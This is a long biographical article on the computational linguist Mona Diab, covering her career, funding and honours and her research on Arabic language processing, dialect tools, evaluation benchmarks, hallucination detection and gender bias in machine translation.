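# Mona Diab's career: from Arabic language processing to directing Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute

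## Education, posts and funding: what the CVs and official notices record

Mona Diab is an Egyptian-born computational linguist who became director of the Language Technologies Institute (LTI) at Carnegie Mellon University in August 2023. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems, such as translation software and chatbots, that analyse, translate or produce human language. Diab has worked on many languages and problems, but she is known mainly for her work on Arabic.

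Arabic is difficult for software because people write one variety and speak another. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the shared formal language of news, books and official speech. In everyday conversation, most people use dialectal Arabic, a family of local varieties that differ from MSA and from one another in vocabulary, grammar and spelling. The word for "now" is *al-an* in MSA, *dilwa'ti* in Cairo, *halla'* in Damascus and *daba* in Casablanca. A program trained on newspapers will therefore make mistakes on a blog post in Cairo's dialect, and the lack of an agreed spelling for the dialects makes them harder still to process.

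Most of the dates in Diab's career come from three CVs that she posted while she taught at George Washington University, two from 2013 and one from late 2016. A CV is good evidence for a degree, a post or a grant, because a university or funder could easily contradict a false entry. CVs are less reliable on months and job titles, and hers differ in several places. Neither a CV nor an employer's press notice can establish influence, such as whether other researchers used her software or whether a company changed a product because of her. Evidence for that has to come from published papers and from the people who used the work.

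### From Cairo to a Maryland doctorate

Diab took two first degrees in Cairo, studying for both at once for more than two years. She trained as a tourist guide at Helwan University from 1986 to 1990, majoring in Egyptology and archaeology. In January 1988 she also began a computer science degree at the American University in Cairo, which she finished in 1992. *Ethical by Design* (Mills and Murray, 2024), in that university's magazine, also gives her class year as 1992.

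Diab's first jobs drew on both her degrees. According to her CV from early 2013, she was a freelance licensed guide in Cairo from 1991 to 1995, read the English news on Saudi national radio for some months in 1992 and 1993, and then worked as a software engineer at a regional computing centre in Cairo under the United Nations Development Programme. She moved to the United States in 1995 for a master's degree in computer science at George Washington University, which she completed in 1997, specialising in machine learning and artificial intelligence.

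Diab earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland, where she worked under the computational linguist Philip Resnik from 1997 to August 2003. Her thesis was on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence. In the second half of 2003 she was a research associate with the linguist Dan Jurafsky at the University of Colorado.

Diab then spent a year at Stanford, from January 2004 to January 2005, again with Jurafsky as her mentor. According to all three CVs, this was a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job for someone who already holds a PhD, and she took no degree there. She also ran Stanford's colloquium series in computational linguistics while she was there, according to the *Academic Services* page on her George Washington website.

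### Columbia, George Washington, industry and Carnegie Mellon

In February 2005 Diab joined Columbia University's Center for Computational Learning Systems, a research unit in New York, and she stayed until December 2012. The CVs agree on those two dates but on little about the years between them. The two CVs from 2013 list the same ranks, while her 2016 CV has them in a different arrangement.

| Post at Columbia | 2013 CVs | 2016 CV |
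|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral research scientist | Feb–Jun 2005 | no entry |
| Associate research scientist | Jul 2005–Jan 2009 | Feb 2005–Aug 2009 |
| Research scientist | Feb 2009–Dec 2012 | Sep 2009–Dec 2012 |
| Adjunct assistant professor | no entry | Sep 2007–Aug 2009 |
| Adjunct associate professor | Feb 2009–Dec 2012 | Sep 2009–Dec 2012 |

Only Columbia's personnel records could settle which is right, but the answer matters less than the kind of posts she held. Diab was a research officer, outside the regular professorial ranks, although she ran her own grants and supervised doctoral students. She also sat on a Columbia committee seeking professorial titles for people in her position, according to George Washington University's *Service* page about her.

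George Washington University hired Diab as an associate professor in January 2013 and later promoted her to full professor. She directed an NLP laboratory there called CARE4Lang, which had about 20 active members by 2016.

The 2016 CV ends before Diab's move to industry, and the sources for later years, a handful of short biographies and a press notice, seldom give dates. She joined Amazon in about 2017 and Facebook, now Meta, a couple of years later, though the month of the second move remains unclear. Two sources describe her Amazon job differently but don't conflict, since one gives her rank and the other her role. *New LTI Director To Pursue Responsible AI at CMU*, Carnegie Mellon University's notice of her appointment, lists her as a principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. The biography for *Towards a Responsible NLP*, her May 2023 talk at the University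 of Edinburgh, describes her as leading the project behind Lex, Amazon's service for building chatbots.

Sources also differ on her title at Meta. The Edinburgh biography lists her as an "AI Research Scientist". Three months later, Carnegie Mellon described her as the company's "lead responsible AI scientist". Responsible AI is work on the fairness, safety, accountability and social effects of AI systems. The longer title probably reflects neither a promotion nor a generous description by her new employer, because it already appears in an undated biography at Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. That biography seems to be older than the Edinburgh one, since it lists her as vice-president of a professional body and the Edinburgh biography lists her as its president.

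Both biographies also record that Diab was still a full professor at George Washington, on leave, throughout her time at Meta, and was still the director of her laboratory there. The Carnegie Mellon notice omits this and lists the professorship as a past post that came before Meta, which makes it look as if she left universities and later returned.

Diab had dealt with Carnegie Mellon people long before 2023. In 2006 she advised Meaningful Machines, a New York translation company, where her contact was Jaime Carbonell, the LTI's founder and first director. From 2013 she led a project with Kemal Oflazer of Carnegie Mellon's Qatar campus.

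Carnegie Mellon's notice of August 2023 is the strongest evidence that Diab directs the LTI, and Mills and Murray also introduced her as its director in 2024. Official evidence that she still held the post in late 2026 is weaker. The parent school has since become the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science, the name used in Wein's *Obituary* (2026), a university article of November 2026 about the LTI professor Alex Hauptmann. Wein does not mention who runs the institute. There is no sign of a successor to Diab, but the dated statements that she holds the post are now about two years old or more.

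### Who paid for the research

Diab reported in 2016 that she had worked on 18 completed grants worth $16.432 million, of which her share was $5.790 million. Six more grants worth $8.785 million were still running, and her share of those was $2.849 million. The table sorts the completed grants by funder. Its rows add up to about $16.7 million, slightly more than the total she reported.

| Funder | Grants | Total value |
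|---|---|---|
| DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department | 8 | $11.16 million |
| IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies | 1 | $3.21 million |
| Technical Support Working Group, a US counter-terrorism technology programme | 2 | $1.72 million |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 2 | $0.38 million |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian science funder | 4 | $0.15 million |
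| Google | 1 | $0.07 million |

American military and intelligence bodies thus account for almost 99 per cent of the money, but Diab seldom contracted with them directly. All eight DARPA grants were subcontracts, mostly under large research firms such as BBN, SRI and IBM, which built whole translation systems and bought in expertise on Arabic. The largest project was worth $5.5 million, of which George Washington University's share was $241,570, or about 4 per cent. Her share of a project therefore reflects the size of her own work better than the project's total does.

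The amounts are also hard to compare, because the method of counting changed from one CV to the next. In early 2013 Diab listed $5.7 million for a DARPA project on finding relations and anomalies in text and speech. That autumn she listed $844,107 for the same project, and by 2016 she listed $5.5 million for all the partners and $795,000 for George Washington University. She first listed a 2007 NSA grant at $620,000 a year for three years, and later at $36,000 in total. If the earlier figure is correct, the 2016 total is about $1.8 million too low, though the military and intelligence share would barely change.

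The grant titles, which are the main evidence, indicate fairly clearly that these agencies first wanted to translate Arabic into English. DARPA's GALE programme paid for two large projects on this between 2005 and 2011. A related programme, MADCAT, dealt with Arabic on paper, which software had to convert from page images into text before it could be translated.

From 2009, the grant titles shift towards everyday language. The Technical Support Working Group paid for "cross language blog alerts", and in 2011 DARPA's BOLT programme began to fund translation, tools and annotation guidelines for the dialects. A 2012 grant for dialect software includes "industrialization and insertion" in its title, which presumably meant turning research code into software a government office could run. The shift probably happened because people were by then writing online in their own dialects, which systems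 built only for Modern Standard Arabic could not process.

The intelligence agencies also funded research on what writers meant and how they related to one another. IARPA's $3.21 million went to a study of shifts of power in online and other social communication. The NSA paid for work on "committed belief", meaning whether a writer presents something as a fact or only as a possibility.

Civilian funders supported different subjects in smaller amounts. The NSF funded her work on code-switching, which is switching between languages or dialects within a conversation or sentence. It gave an exploratory grant of $41,000 in 2007, a planning grant of $78,000 in 2010 and a larger award in 2013, which included $295,000 for George Washington. That slow growth suggests that researchers proposed the topic to the NSF, whereas DARPA had already set the goals of its programmes. Google paid for a study of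 opinion in Arabic social media and for a dictionary covering several dialects. The Qatar National Research Fund gave $1.1 million to the project with Oflazer on the small marks that show short vowels in Arabic. Writers usually leave these marks out, so one written form can stand for several words, and the researchers looked for the most useful set to put back.

Eleven of the 18 completed grants also list Nizar Habash or Owen Rambow, the two Columbia colleagues with whom Diab founded CADIM, a research group on Arabic dialects, in June 2005. That was six years before BOLT's funding for dialect work began. The list of grants doesn't show whether CADIM helped persuade DARPA that dialects mattered or was simply ready when the agency reached that view.

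### Elected offices and honours

Diab's colleagues have repeatedly elected her to office in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. According to Diab's *Elected Positions*, she was a board member of its special interest group on the lexicon (words and their meanings) from 2007, secretary from 2010 and president from October 2013, for a term running to September 2016. She became president of the group for Semitic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew, in November 2011, and sat on the board of the ACL's North American chapter from January 2012 to the summer of 2014. By May 2023 she was president of SIGDAT, the ACL group that organizes EMNLP, one of the field's largest conferences.

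At Columbia she was one of six senators who represented more than 3,000 research officers. Her term began in August 2011 according to the 2013 CVs, but in August 2009 according to the 2016 CV. The earlier date is more likely because George Washington University's page about her also lists autumn 2009.

An election shows that colleagues trusted her to run things, but it is only indirect evidence about her research. Her teaching outside the university is slightly better evidence. She and Habash designed a tutorial on processing Arabic dialects and gave it seven times between 2006 and 2014, at conferences in cities including Boston, Marrakech and Doha. By her own count, at least 355 people attended, over 100 of them in Cairo in 2009.

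Diab's best-documented honour is her election as a fellow of the ACL in 2023, which the society's secretary, Zhao, announced in *ACL Fellows 2023*. She was one of five fellows that year. The one-sentence citation credits her work on Arabic and on word meaning, and also "democratizing NLP to wider and less privileged communities". Senior people in her field made this judgement, with no employer's interest in it, but the citation does not give their evidence.

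Her biographies feature one other honour, a 2023 award from the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language, a Saudi body. The source is *Speaker Details*, an undated page from the Arab Academy for Science, Technology and Maritime Transport (AAST) in Egypt. The page also mentions a place on an MIT Technology Review list of leading AI scientists of Arab descent. Organisers usually take such biographies from the speaker, so both items are second-hand. The award would need an announcement from the King Salman academy to be as well documented as the fellowship.

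## Arabic tools and language benchmarks: published experiments from Maryland to George Washington University

Diab's ACL fellowship citation mentions word meaning and Arabic, and she began with word meaning. In the 1990s, the best programs for word sense disambiguation learned from sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. Marking was slow and expensive, and in most languages nobody had done it. In *An Unsupervised Method for Multilingual Word Sense Tagging Using Parallel Corpora* (2000), Diab proposed getting the same information from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. She and her adviser, Resnik, published a fuller version, *An Unsupervised Method for Word Sense Tagging using Parallel Corpora* (2002). Her doctoral thesis, *Word Sense Disambiguation Within a Multilingual Framework* (2003), contains the detailed tests.

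### Finding a word's sense in its translations

The method relies on choices that translators have already made. English "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, but a French translator has to write *rive* for the river and *banque* for the money. If *rive* also translates "shore" elsewhere, then "bank" and "shore" probably share some meaning. The right sense of "bank" is likely to be the one closest to "shore". The thesis turns this into five steps:

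1. A program aligns the two texts word by word, pairing each English noun with its French counterpart.
2. It groups the English words that have the same French translation. *Rive* gives the group "bank, shore", and *banque* gives "bank, repository".
3. It compares the dictionary senses of the words in each group. The Collins Cobuild dictionary has five senses of "bank" and two of "shore", which makes ten comparisons.
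4. It picks the closest pair. Here these are the raised ground along a river or lake and the land along the edge of a sea, lake or wide river. Every "bank" that matches *rive* gets that sense.
5. It copies the sense labels across to the French words.

Diab's own example also shows a weakness in the method. Its result depends on which other words are in the group. In the *banque* group, the sense of "bank" closest to "repository" is a store of something, as in "blood bank", so the method picks that sense instead of the financial one, which is what *banque* usually means.

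For the experiments, Diab used WordNet, a computer-readable dictionary that arranges about 69,000 noun concepts in a hierarchy. She compared senses with a measure that Resnik had devised:

sim(c₁, c₂) = max [−log p(c)]

Here c₁ and c₂ are two senses, c is any category that contains both, and p(c) is the probability that a noun in a large body of text belongs to that category. If two senses share only a vast category such as "entity", p(c) is near 1 and the similarity is near 0. The waterside senses of "bank" and "shore" are both kinds of "geological formation", a much rarer category, so their similarity is higher.

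Testing this required a translated text in which people had marked the word senses, and Diab knew of no suitable one. She took 1,071 nouns from three *Wall Street Journal* articles that the organisers of SENSEVAL-2, a contest for word sense programs, had already marked. She added about 5.5 million words of other English text to these articles and ran everything through commercial translation programs, two each for French, Spanish and Arabic.

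The table gives some of her results. Precision is the percentage of the program's answers that were right, and recall is the percentage of all test nouns that it got right. The F-score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Translations used | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, one translation program | 60.0 | 51.5 | 55.43 |
| Arabic, both programs | 64.5 | 53.0 | 58.19 |
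| French and Spanish, keeping only senses they agree on | 67.6 | 49.6 | 57.22 |
| Arabic and French, keeping senses from either | 61.6 | 56.4 | 58.89 |

The best F-score exceeded those of all contest systems trained without hand-marked examples and matched those of some trained with them. French and Spanish gave the highest precision because they are closely related and tend to support the same answers. Adding Arabic, which is more distant from English, helped the program get more of the nouns right.

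Even so, the best version failed on more than four nouns in ten. The method could not handle roughly a third of the nouns because one foreign word always matched one English word, which left nothing to compare. For example, the programs always translated "priest" as *prêtre* and "vicar" as *curé*. Foreign words can also be ambiguous, as with French *baie*, which put "bay", "cove" and "berry" in one group. Diab reported no baseline, such as the score for always choosing a word's most common sense, because the contest organisers had used none. Without one, it is hard to judge how much the translations contributed.

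The fifth step mattered most for Arabic because it gave Arabic words sense labels without needing an existing Arabic sense dictionary. Diab then considered whether the results could seed an Arabic WordNet. To prepare the Arabic text, she wrote a simple pattern-matching program that cut prefixes and suffixes off words. She returned to the problem of separating them during her year at Stanford.

### Splitting and labelling Arabic text

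Arabic writers attach short words such as "and", "by" and "their" to the word next to them. A program has to separate these pieces before it can parse or translate a sentence. This is a form of tokenization, the splitting of text into units for analysis. *Automatic Tagging of Arabic Text*, a 2004 paper by Diab, Kadri Hacioglu and Jurafsky, showed that methods developed for English could do this well. Hacioglu worked on speech and language at the University of Colorado.

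Their example was a single written word meaning "and by their virtues". In Latin letters, without its short vowels, it is *wbHsnAthm*.

| Letters | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| w | and | first prefix |
| b | by | second prefix |
| HsnAt | virtues | main word |
| hm | their | suffix |

The same letters also occur as part of ordinary words. The *w* in *wld*, "boy", doesn't mean "and", so a program that always cuts off an initial *w* would wrongly split the word. The researchers therefore treated tokenization as a task of labeling individual letters. The program chose one of six labels for each letter, based on the five letters on either side and the labels it had already assigned.

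A support vector machine made the choice. This kind of program represents each training example as a point whose position depends on features such as the neighbouring letters, then finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of points. It labels a new example according to which side of the boundary the example falls on, and it can handle six labels by combining several boundaries.

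Diab and colleagues used the same method to tag parts of speech, with 24 possible tags, and to mark short phrases of nine types. They trained it on 4,000 sentences from the Arabic Treebank, a collection of Agence France-Presse news articles with hand-checked grammatical labels, and tested it on another 400.

| Task | Arabic score | Best simple baseline | Same method on English |
|---|---|---|---|
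| Tokenization (F-score) | 99.12 | 93.71 | not reported |
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 95.49% | 92.2% | 94.97% |
| Phrases (F-score) | 92.08 | not reported | 93.05 |

A baseline using a few rules and a dictionary of about 47,000 entries already scored 93.71 on tokenization, a task the researchers called "quite easy". For parts of speech, a baseline that gave each word its most common tag was right 92.2 per cent of the time. Half of the remaining errors came from confusing nouns with adjectives, partly because the training data was inconsistent. For example, the Arabic for "United" in "United Nations" was tagged sometimes as a noun and sometimes as an adjective.

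The more important result is that a general method did about as well on Arabic as on English when trained on similar amounts of data. Arabic had few language tools at the time, and many researchers regarded its word structure as a special obstacle. The Arabic data, though, was limited to five months of formal text from one news agency.

### CADIM and the dialects

Everyday Arabic breaks many of the patterns in newspaper text. In Egyptian Arabic, *b* at the start of a verb marks the present tense, as in *byiktib*, "he writes", while the MSA prefix *b* means "by" or "with". Egyptians also negate a verb by putting *ma* before it and *sh* after it, as in *makatabsh*, "he didn't write". The 2004 program could not separate the suffix *sh*. Vocabulary varies too, even between dialects. In a 2019 notice from NYU Abu Dhabi, Habash gave the example of *mashi*, which means "OK" in Cairo and Beirut but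 "no" in Sana'a.

Diab and Habash (2007) pointed out in *Arabic Dialect Processing Tutorial* that Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is no Arab's native language. Diab, Habash and Rambow had set up CADIM in 2005 to build tools for the dialects that people grow up speaking. These dialects had very little labelled text, so the group planned to adapt what already existed for MSA, as Habash (2005) explained in *Postdoctoral Research Scientist Position in Arabic Dialect NLP at Columbia University*, his advertisement for the group's first research post. He also wanted to use explicit knowledge of grammar, presumably because there was too little dialect text for a program to learn everything from examples.

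By 2010 the group was also producing its own dialect data. *COLABA* (Diab, Habash and colleagues, 2010) described a large project to label dialect blogs by hand and build tools to process them. One tool, DIRA, expanded search terms so that a query in MSA could find blog posts in dialect. The founders later moved to different universities, and NYU Abu Dhabi's *Computational Approaches to Modeling Language Lab* describes CADIM as a consortium of three laboratories at Stony Brook, George Washington and NYU Abu Dhabi.

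The best-known software from these researchers is MADAMIRA, which analyses the form of Arabic words. Written without vowels, *ktb* can be *kataba*, "he wrote", or *kutub*, "books". MADAMIRA finds the possible readings of a word and chooses the one that fits the sentence. *MADAMIRA* (2014) combined two earlier systems, MADA by Habash and Rambow and AMIRA by Diab and colleagues, which used the same kind of classifier as the 2004 tools. The combined system was more than ten times as fast as either.

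The MADAMIRA paper has nine authors, including Arfath Pasha, who is listed first, and Mohamed Al-Badrashiny. A Stony Brook University page lists 583 citations of the paper in Scopus, an index of academic publications. That is good evidence that researchers knew the software, though they may cite software they use daily or mention only in passing.

A program must identify the variety of Arabic in a text before it can choose the right tool. In *Sentence Level Dialect Identification in Arabic*, Elfardy and Diab (2013) built a system to classify sentences as MSA or Egyptian. It first labelled each word, then combined those labels with other features of the sentence to choose the more probable variety. On a collection of online comments, it was right 85.5 per cent of the time, against 80.9 per cent for an earlier system, which means it made about a quarter fewer errors. The test covered only MSA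 and Egyptian, but real comments come in many dialects and often mix them with MSA.

### Shared tasks on similarity and code-switching

Diab also helped design tests for other researchers' systems. The publication list on her George Washington University website shows her as a co-organiser of two series of shared tasks, in which every team receives the same data and is scored in the same way, so that differences in the scores reflect the systems.

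The first began in 2012, when Eneko Agirre, Daniel Cer, Diab and Aitor Gonzalez-Agirre ran a pilot on semantic textual similarity, the task of scoring how close two texts are in meaning. People had rated pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing an instrument" would fall in between, because the second sentence doesn't say which instrument. The scale therefore gives more information than a yes-or-no judgment of whether two sentences match.

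The organisers scored each system by the Pearson correlation between its ratings and human ratings. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It measures agreement about relative closeness, so a system that rated every pair one point too low would still score 1. This hardly matters for a search engine that ranks results, but it would matter to anyone who needed to know whether two sentences meant the same thing.

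By 2014 the task covered more than one language, and in 2016 it included pairs whose two sentences were in different languages. Diab's 2016 CV lists an early grant of $25,000 from DARPA, through IBM, for a pilot framework on the subject.

The other series dealt with code-switching, the subject of several of her NSF grants. Thamar Solorio led the organisers of the first shared task, in 2014, who included Diab, Julia Hirschberg and Pascale Fung. The task was to identify the languages in mixed text, where one label per sentence isn't enough. Mixed Arabic is especially hard because MSA and the dialects share many written words, and a shared word doesn't show which one the writer is using. Elfardy, Al-Badrashiny and Diab presented AIDA, a system for mixed Arabic, at the same workshop. A second shared task followed in 2016.

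Diab's laboratory also entered contests that she helped to organise. In 2016 Hanan Aldarmaki and Diab submitted a system for the similarity task, and Al-Badrashiny and Diab submitted one for code-switching. Organisers who compete know the data and scoring rules unusually well, so their results would be more convincing on a test that someone else ran.

### The George Washington laboratory

At George Washington, Diab continued to work on both of her main subjects in her laboratory, CARE4Lang. In 2015 Maryam Aminian, Mahmoud Ghoneim and Diab won a best paper award at a translation workshop for a method of handling "false friends", words that look alike but mean different things, such as *mashi* in Cairo and Sana'a. Their method drew partly on word alignments in parallel text, the same kind of evidence used in Diab's thesis.

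The laboratory also made tools for people who label data. Its members worked with Ossama Obeid, Houda Bouamor, Kemal Oflazer and others to build MANDIAC, a website for adding vowel marks to Arabic text by hand. MANDIAC won a best poster award from the Qatar National Research Fund in 2016. Because the fund was also paying for the researchers' work on vowel marks, the award is weaker evidence of quality than the workshop prize.

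Most of this research ended in a benchmark score, which allows a fair comparison between programs but covers only part of what users need. The tokenization score of 99.12, for example, measures agreement with the Treebank's labels in 400 news sentences. Researchers would have had to watch Arabic speakers use the software to learn whether someone in Cairo could search a forum more easily or a translator had fewer mistakes to correct.

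### What replaced these tools, and what remains hard

Most of these programs are now mainly of historical interest. They ran in a pipeline, where one program split the words, another tagged them, and a third translated or searched, so an early mistake could spoil every later step. From the mid-2010s, neural networks learned to translate whole sentences directly from examples. Today's large language models work on raw text and seldom need a separate part-of-speech tagger. They still split words into pieces, but mainly by how common the letter sequences are rather than by grammar.

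Dialects are still a problem, though a different one. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both MSA and the local dialect. An OpenAI model wrote the first drafts, and 26 native speakers revised them and translated them into dialect.

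In one test, the models chose the culturally appropriate reply from three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. In another, they had to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, and GlotLID, a language identification program, checked whether they had done so. The table shows the two large commercial models and two small ones built for Arabic.

| Model | Right reply, MSA | Right reply, dialect | Wrote in the requested dialect |
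|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 50.5% |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| ALLaM-7B | 41.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

The two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer have much trouble understanding dialect, at least in a multiple-choice test, where they score almost the same in dialect as in Modern Standard Arabic. They are much worse at writing in a particular dialect. The small models' results suggest that the two skills are largely separate, since Hala often picked the right reply but almost never wrote in the right dialect, while ALLaM did poorly at picking replies and much better at writing. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

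Translation scores from the same study call for more caution. Al Kautsar and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade translations from MSA into dialect on a scale of 1 to 5. Its own translations averaged 4.53, and those by native speakers averaged 3.86. GPT-5 may translate better than the native speakers, whose dialect versions sometimes kept the style of the MSA originals. Its grades may also be biased towards its own style. The researchers compared a sample of the grades with human ones and found adequate agreement, but also some variation that they could not dismiss.

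The dialect-writing scores also depend on a program, GlotLID, which does the same kind of job as Elfardy and Diab's 2013 system. GlotLID makes mistakes, and when the researchers asked GPT-5 for MSA, it classified the result as MSA only 72 per cent of the time. Habash noted in 2019 that many short phrases belong to several dialects at once, and the models were writing only one line of conversation. Some of the replies marked wrong may therefore sound natural in the country in question, but only people from that country could judge.

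## Amazon and Meta: published studies and claims about products

Diab's papers from her years in industry show what she studied, but most statements about her effect on products come from short biographies and interviews. Amazon and Meta seldom explain which research went into a product or who was responsible for a change.

### Lex and the context of a conversation

Businesses use Lex, Amazon's chatbot service, for tasks such as taking bookings or answering questions about a bill. Each business lists intents, which are things a customer might want to do, such as "book a room", and slots, which are the details the chatbot needs for each intent, such as a city and a date. The software then has to work out which intent a message expresses and find the slots in it. Diab led the Lex project, but her biography at Underline doesn't list any features that she or her team added.

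One of Diab's papers from Amazon, *CASA-NLU* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), deals with a common weakness of such chatbots, many of which interpreted each message on its own. If a chatbot asks "Which city?" and the customer answers "Boston", the answer alone doesn't show what the customer wants to do. Most systems left this problem to a later stage, where hand-written rules kept track of the conversation, so an early mistake could cause several more. *CASA-NLU* instead used the context in the first stage, when interpreting each message. Diab was one of the four authors, and the paper lists her at Amazon AI in Seattle.

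For each turn of the conversation, their model converts the customer's message, its intent and the chatbot's action (such as asking for a missing slot) into numbers. It then takes a weighted average of the current turn and the three before it, and combines the result with the current message to choose an intent. The model learns the weights from examples, so it can give earlier intents little weight when a customer changes the subject and rely mainly on the previous turn when the customer is answering a question.

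The researchers tested the model on two of Amazon's datasets, Booking and Cable. They compared it with a version that ignored context and one that used an older type of neural network to combine the turns. The table shows how often each version predicted the right intent.

| Model | Booking | Cable | Cable, first messages | Cable, later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 91.1% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 48.3% |
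| Context, older network | 94.9% | 66.7% | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| CASA-NLU | 95.2% | 73.9% | 47.4% | 81.3% |

Context helped a lot on Cable but only modestly on Booking, where the new model was barely better than the older network. Context can't explain all of the gain on Cable, because accuracy also rose by seven points on first messages, which have no earlier turns. Perhaps the model learned which intents are common in first messages.

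The improvement would probably be smaller in real use, because the Cable conversations were synthetic and the researchers gave the model the correct intents of earlier turns, which a live chatbot would have to predict. They thanked the Lex science team for its advice but did not report that Lex had adopted the model.

### Checking what a model writes

Diab's next studies focused more on testing systems than on building them. By 2020, neural networks could write fluent summaries of news articles, but they often got facts wrong. Given an article about a woman who had just died at 117, one program wrote that she had died on March 5, 1898, which was her date of birth. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed an automatic check for such errors. The paper lists Diab at George Washington University, but according to a footnote, the authors did most of the work at Amazon Web Services.

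The check has four steps:

1. A program hides a name or noun phrase in a sentence of the summary.
2. A language model writes a question that the hidden phrase would answer.
3. Another model answers the question from the original article.
4. The program scores how many words the two answers share, and averages the scores over all the questions.

For example, one summary listed the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid as returning for a match. The program generated a question about who could return with Reid, and the answer from the article was Ross Wallace rather than Marney, so the sentence received a lower score.

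To test the method, the researchers asked people to judge whether sentences from several summarising programs were faithful to the original articles. The programs made more factual errors when they copied less. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where summaries reuse much of the original wording, an average of 95 per cent of the judges called the best program's sentences faithful. That fell to 61 per cent for the same program on BBC articles, where summaries use mostly new wording.

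FEQA's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the human judgments of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, compared with 0.13 for the next-best measure. On the BBC summaries its correlation was 0.26, and no other measure had a statistically significant one. FEQA was clearly the best automatic check the researchers tried, but a correlation of 0.32 is weak and accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in human judgments. The question-answering model also made mistakes on 22 of 100 questions that they examined by hand. Durmus and colleagues advised leaving the final evaluation to people.

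In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) tried to find the exact words that a model had invented, whereas FEQA scores a whole sentence. The paper lists Diab at Facebook AI Research. Chunting Zhou and Graham Neubig were at the LTI, which Diab would later direct, and Zhou did most of the work during a Facebook internship.

Few texts existed in which people had marked the invented words, so the researchers made their own training data. They removed words from correct translations and had a language model fill the gaps without seeing the source text. They then labeled any word that differed from the correct translation as "invented". Some labels were wrong because the model could fill a gap with a good synonym, but enough were right to train a detector that compared each sentence with its source.

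For the main test, three bilingual people marked the invented words in machine translations of 250 Chinese sentences about patents and COVID-19. The detector's F-score was 65.8 on one translation system's output and 41.9 on another's, while the best baseline scored 29.5 and 9.9. On English summaries, the detector scored between 55 and 66, only two to four points more than a program that checked whether each word or a synonym appeared in the article.

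The researchers also used the detector to improve translation. They trained a system partly on machine-made translations and had it ignore the words the detector had flagged. This raised its score on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, from 19.3 to 20.3. The share of invented words fell from 10.0 to 6.4 per cent. The rise in BLEU is the more convincing result, because the researchers' own detector counted the invented words.

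### Faster translation and gender bias

BLEU can miss errors that matter a great deal to readers. Spanish and German have masculine and feminine forms for most occupations, and translation programs often choose the stereotypical one. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) investigated whether making a program faster worsens this problem. Diab, listed at Facebook AI, was the last of five authors.

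They wrote English sentences that make a person's gender clear, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" Four commercial programs all translated "physician" in this sentence as the masculine Spanish *médico*. The researchers then trained their own translation models and sped them up in several common ways, such as removing layers from the network and storing its numbers less precisely. The table compares their normal model with the fastest combination of these methods.

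| | Spanish, normal | Spanish, fastest | German, normal | German, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to translate the standard test | 3,663 s | 680 s | 3,653 s | 733 s |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Right gender, stereotypical sentences | 80.9% | 73.1% | 67.7% | 61.0% |
| Right gender, other sentences | 44.2% | 34.9% | 39.7% | 23.3% |

Renduchintala and colleagues emphasised that BLEU fell by only 9 per cent in German, while accuracy on sentences that go against the stereotype fell by 41 per cent. An engineer who checked only BLEU would miss most of the damage. But BLEU and accuracy are different scales, so a fairer test of whether speed amplifies bias is to compare accuracy on the two kinds of sentence. In German, accuracy fell by about 7 points on stereotypical sentences and 16 points on the others, which is strong evidence of amplification. In Spanish the falls were 8 and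 9 points, so the evidence there is weak.

Even the normal models chose the right gender less than half the time when a sentence went against the stereotype. But all the test sentences came from templates, and the study did not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary text.

### XGLM and OPT

Diab was also on two large teams at Meta that built general language models. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) introduced XGLM, a model trained on many languages. The version with 7.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) averaged 12.2 on a set of translation tests, compared with 5.0 for a GPT-3 model of similar size from OpenAI and 16.6 for a system trained specifically for translation.

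In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues presented a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. The largest performed about as well as GPT-3, whose full workings OpenAI had not shared with outside researchers. Meta offered its models to researchers, along with the code and a logbook of training problems. Diab is one of 19 authors, and the author list doesn't show what she contributed.

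### Who should label Arabic

At Meta, Diab also returned to Arabic dialects in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022), written with Stevie Bergman, a colleague in the company's Responsible AI group. The paper is about annotation, which means labelling texts so that programs can learn from them. Companies often treat Arabic as a single language and let any Arabic speaker label any text. Yet Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as far apart as Spanish and Romanian, according to the paper, and a harmless word in one dialect can be offensive in another. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco and a style of singing in Yemen. A phrase that wishes someone good health in Syria or Lebanon means "go to hell" in Morocco. An annotator who doesn't know this will mislabel the text, and a program trained on the labels to detect hate speech will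 learn the mistake.

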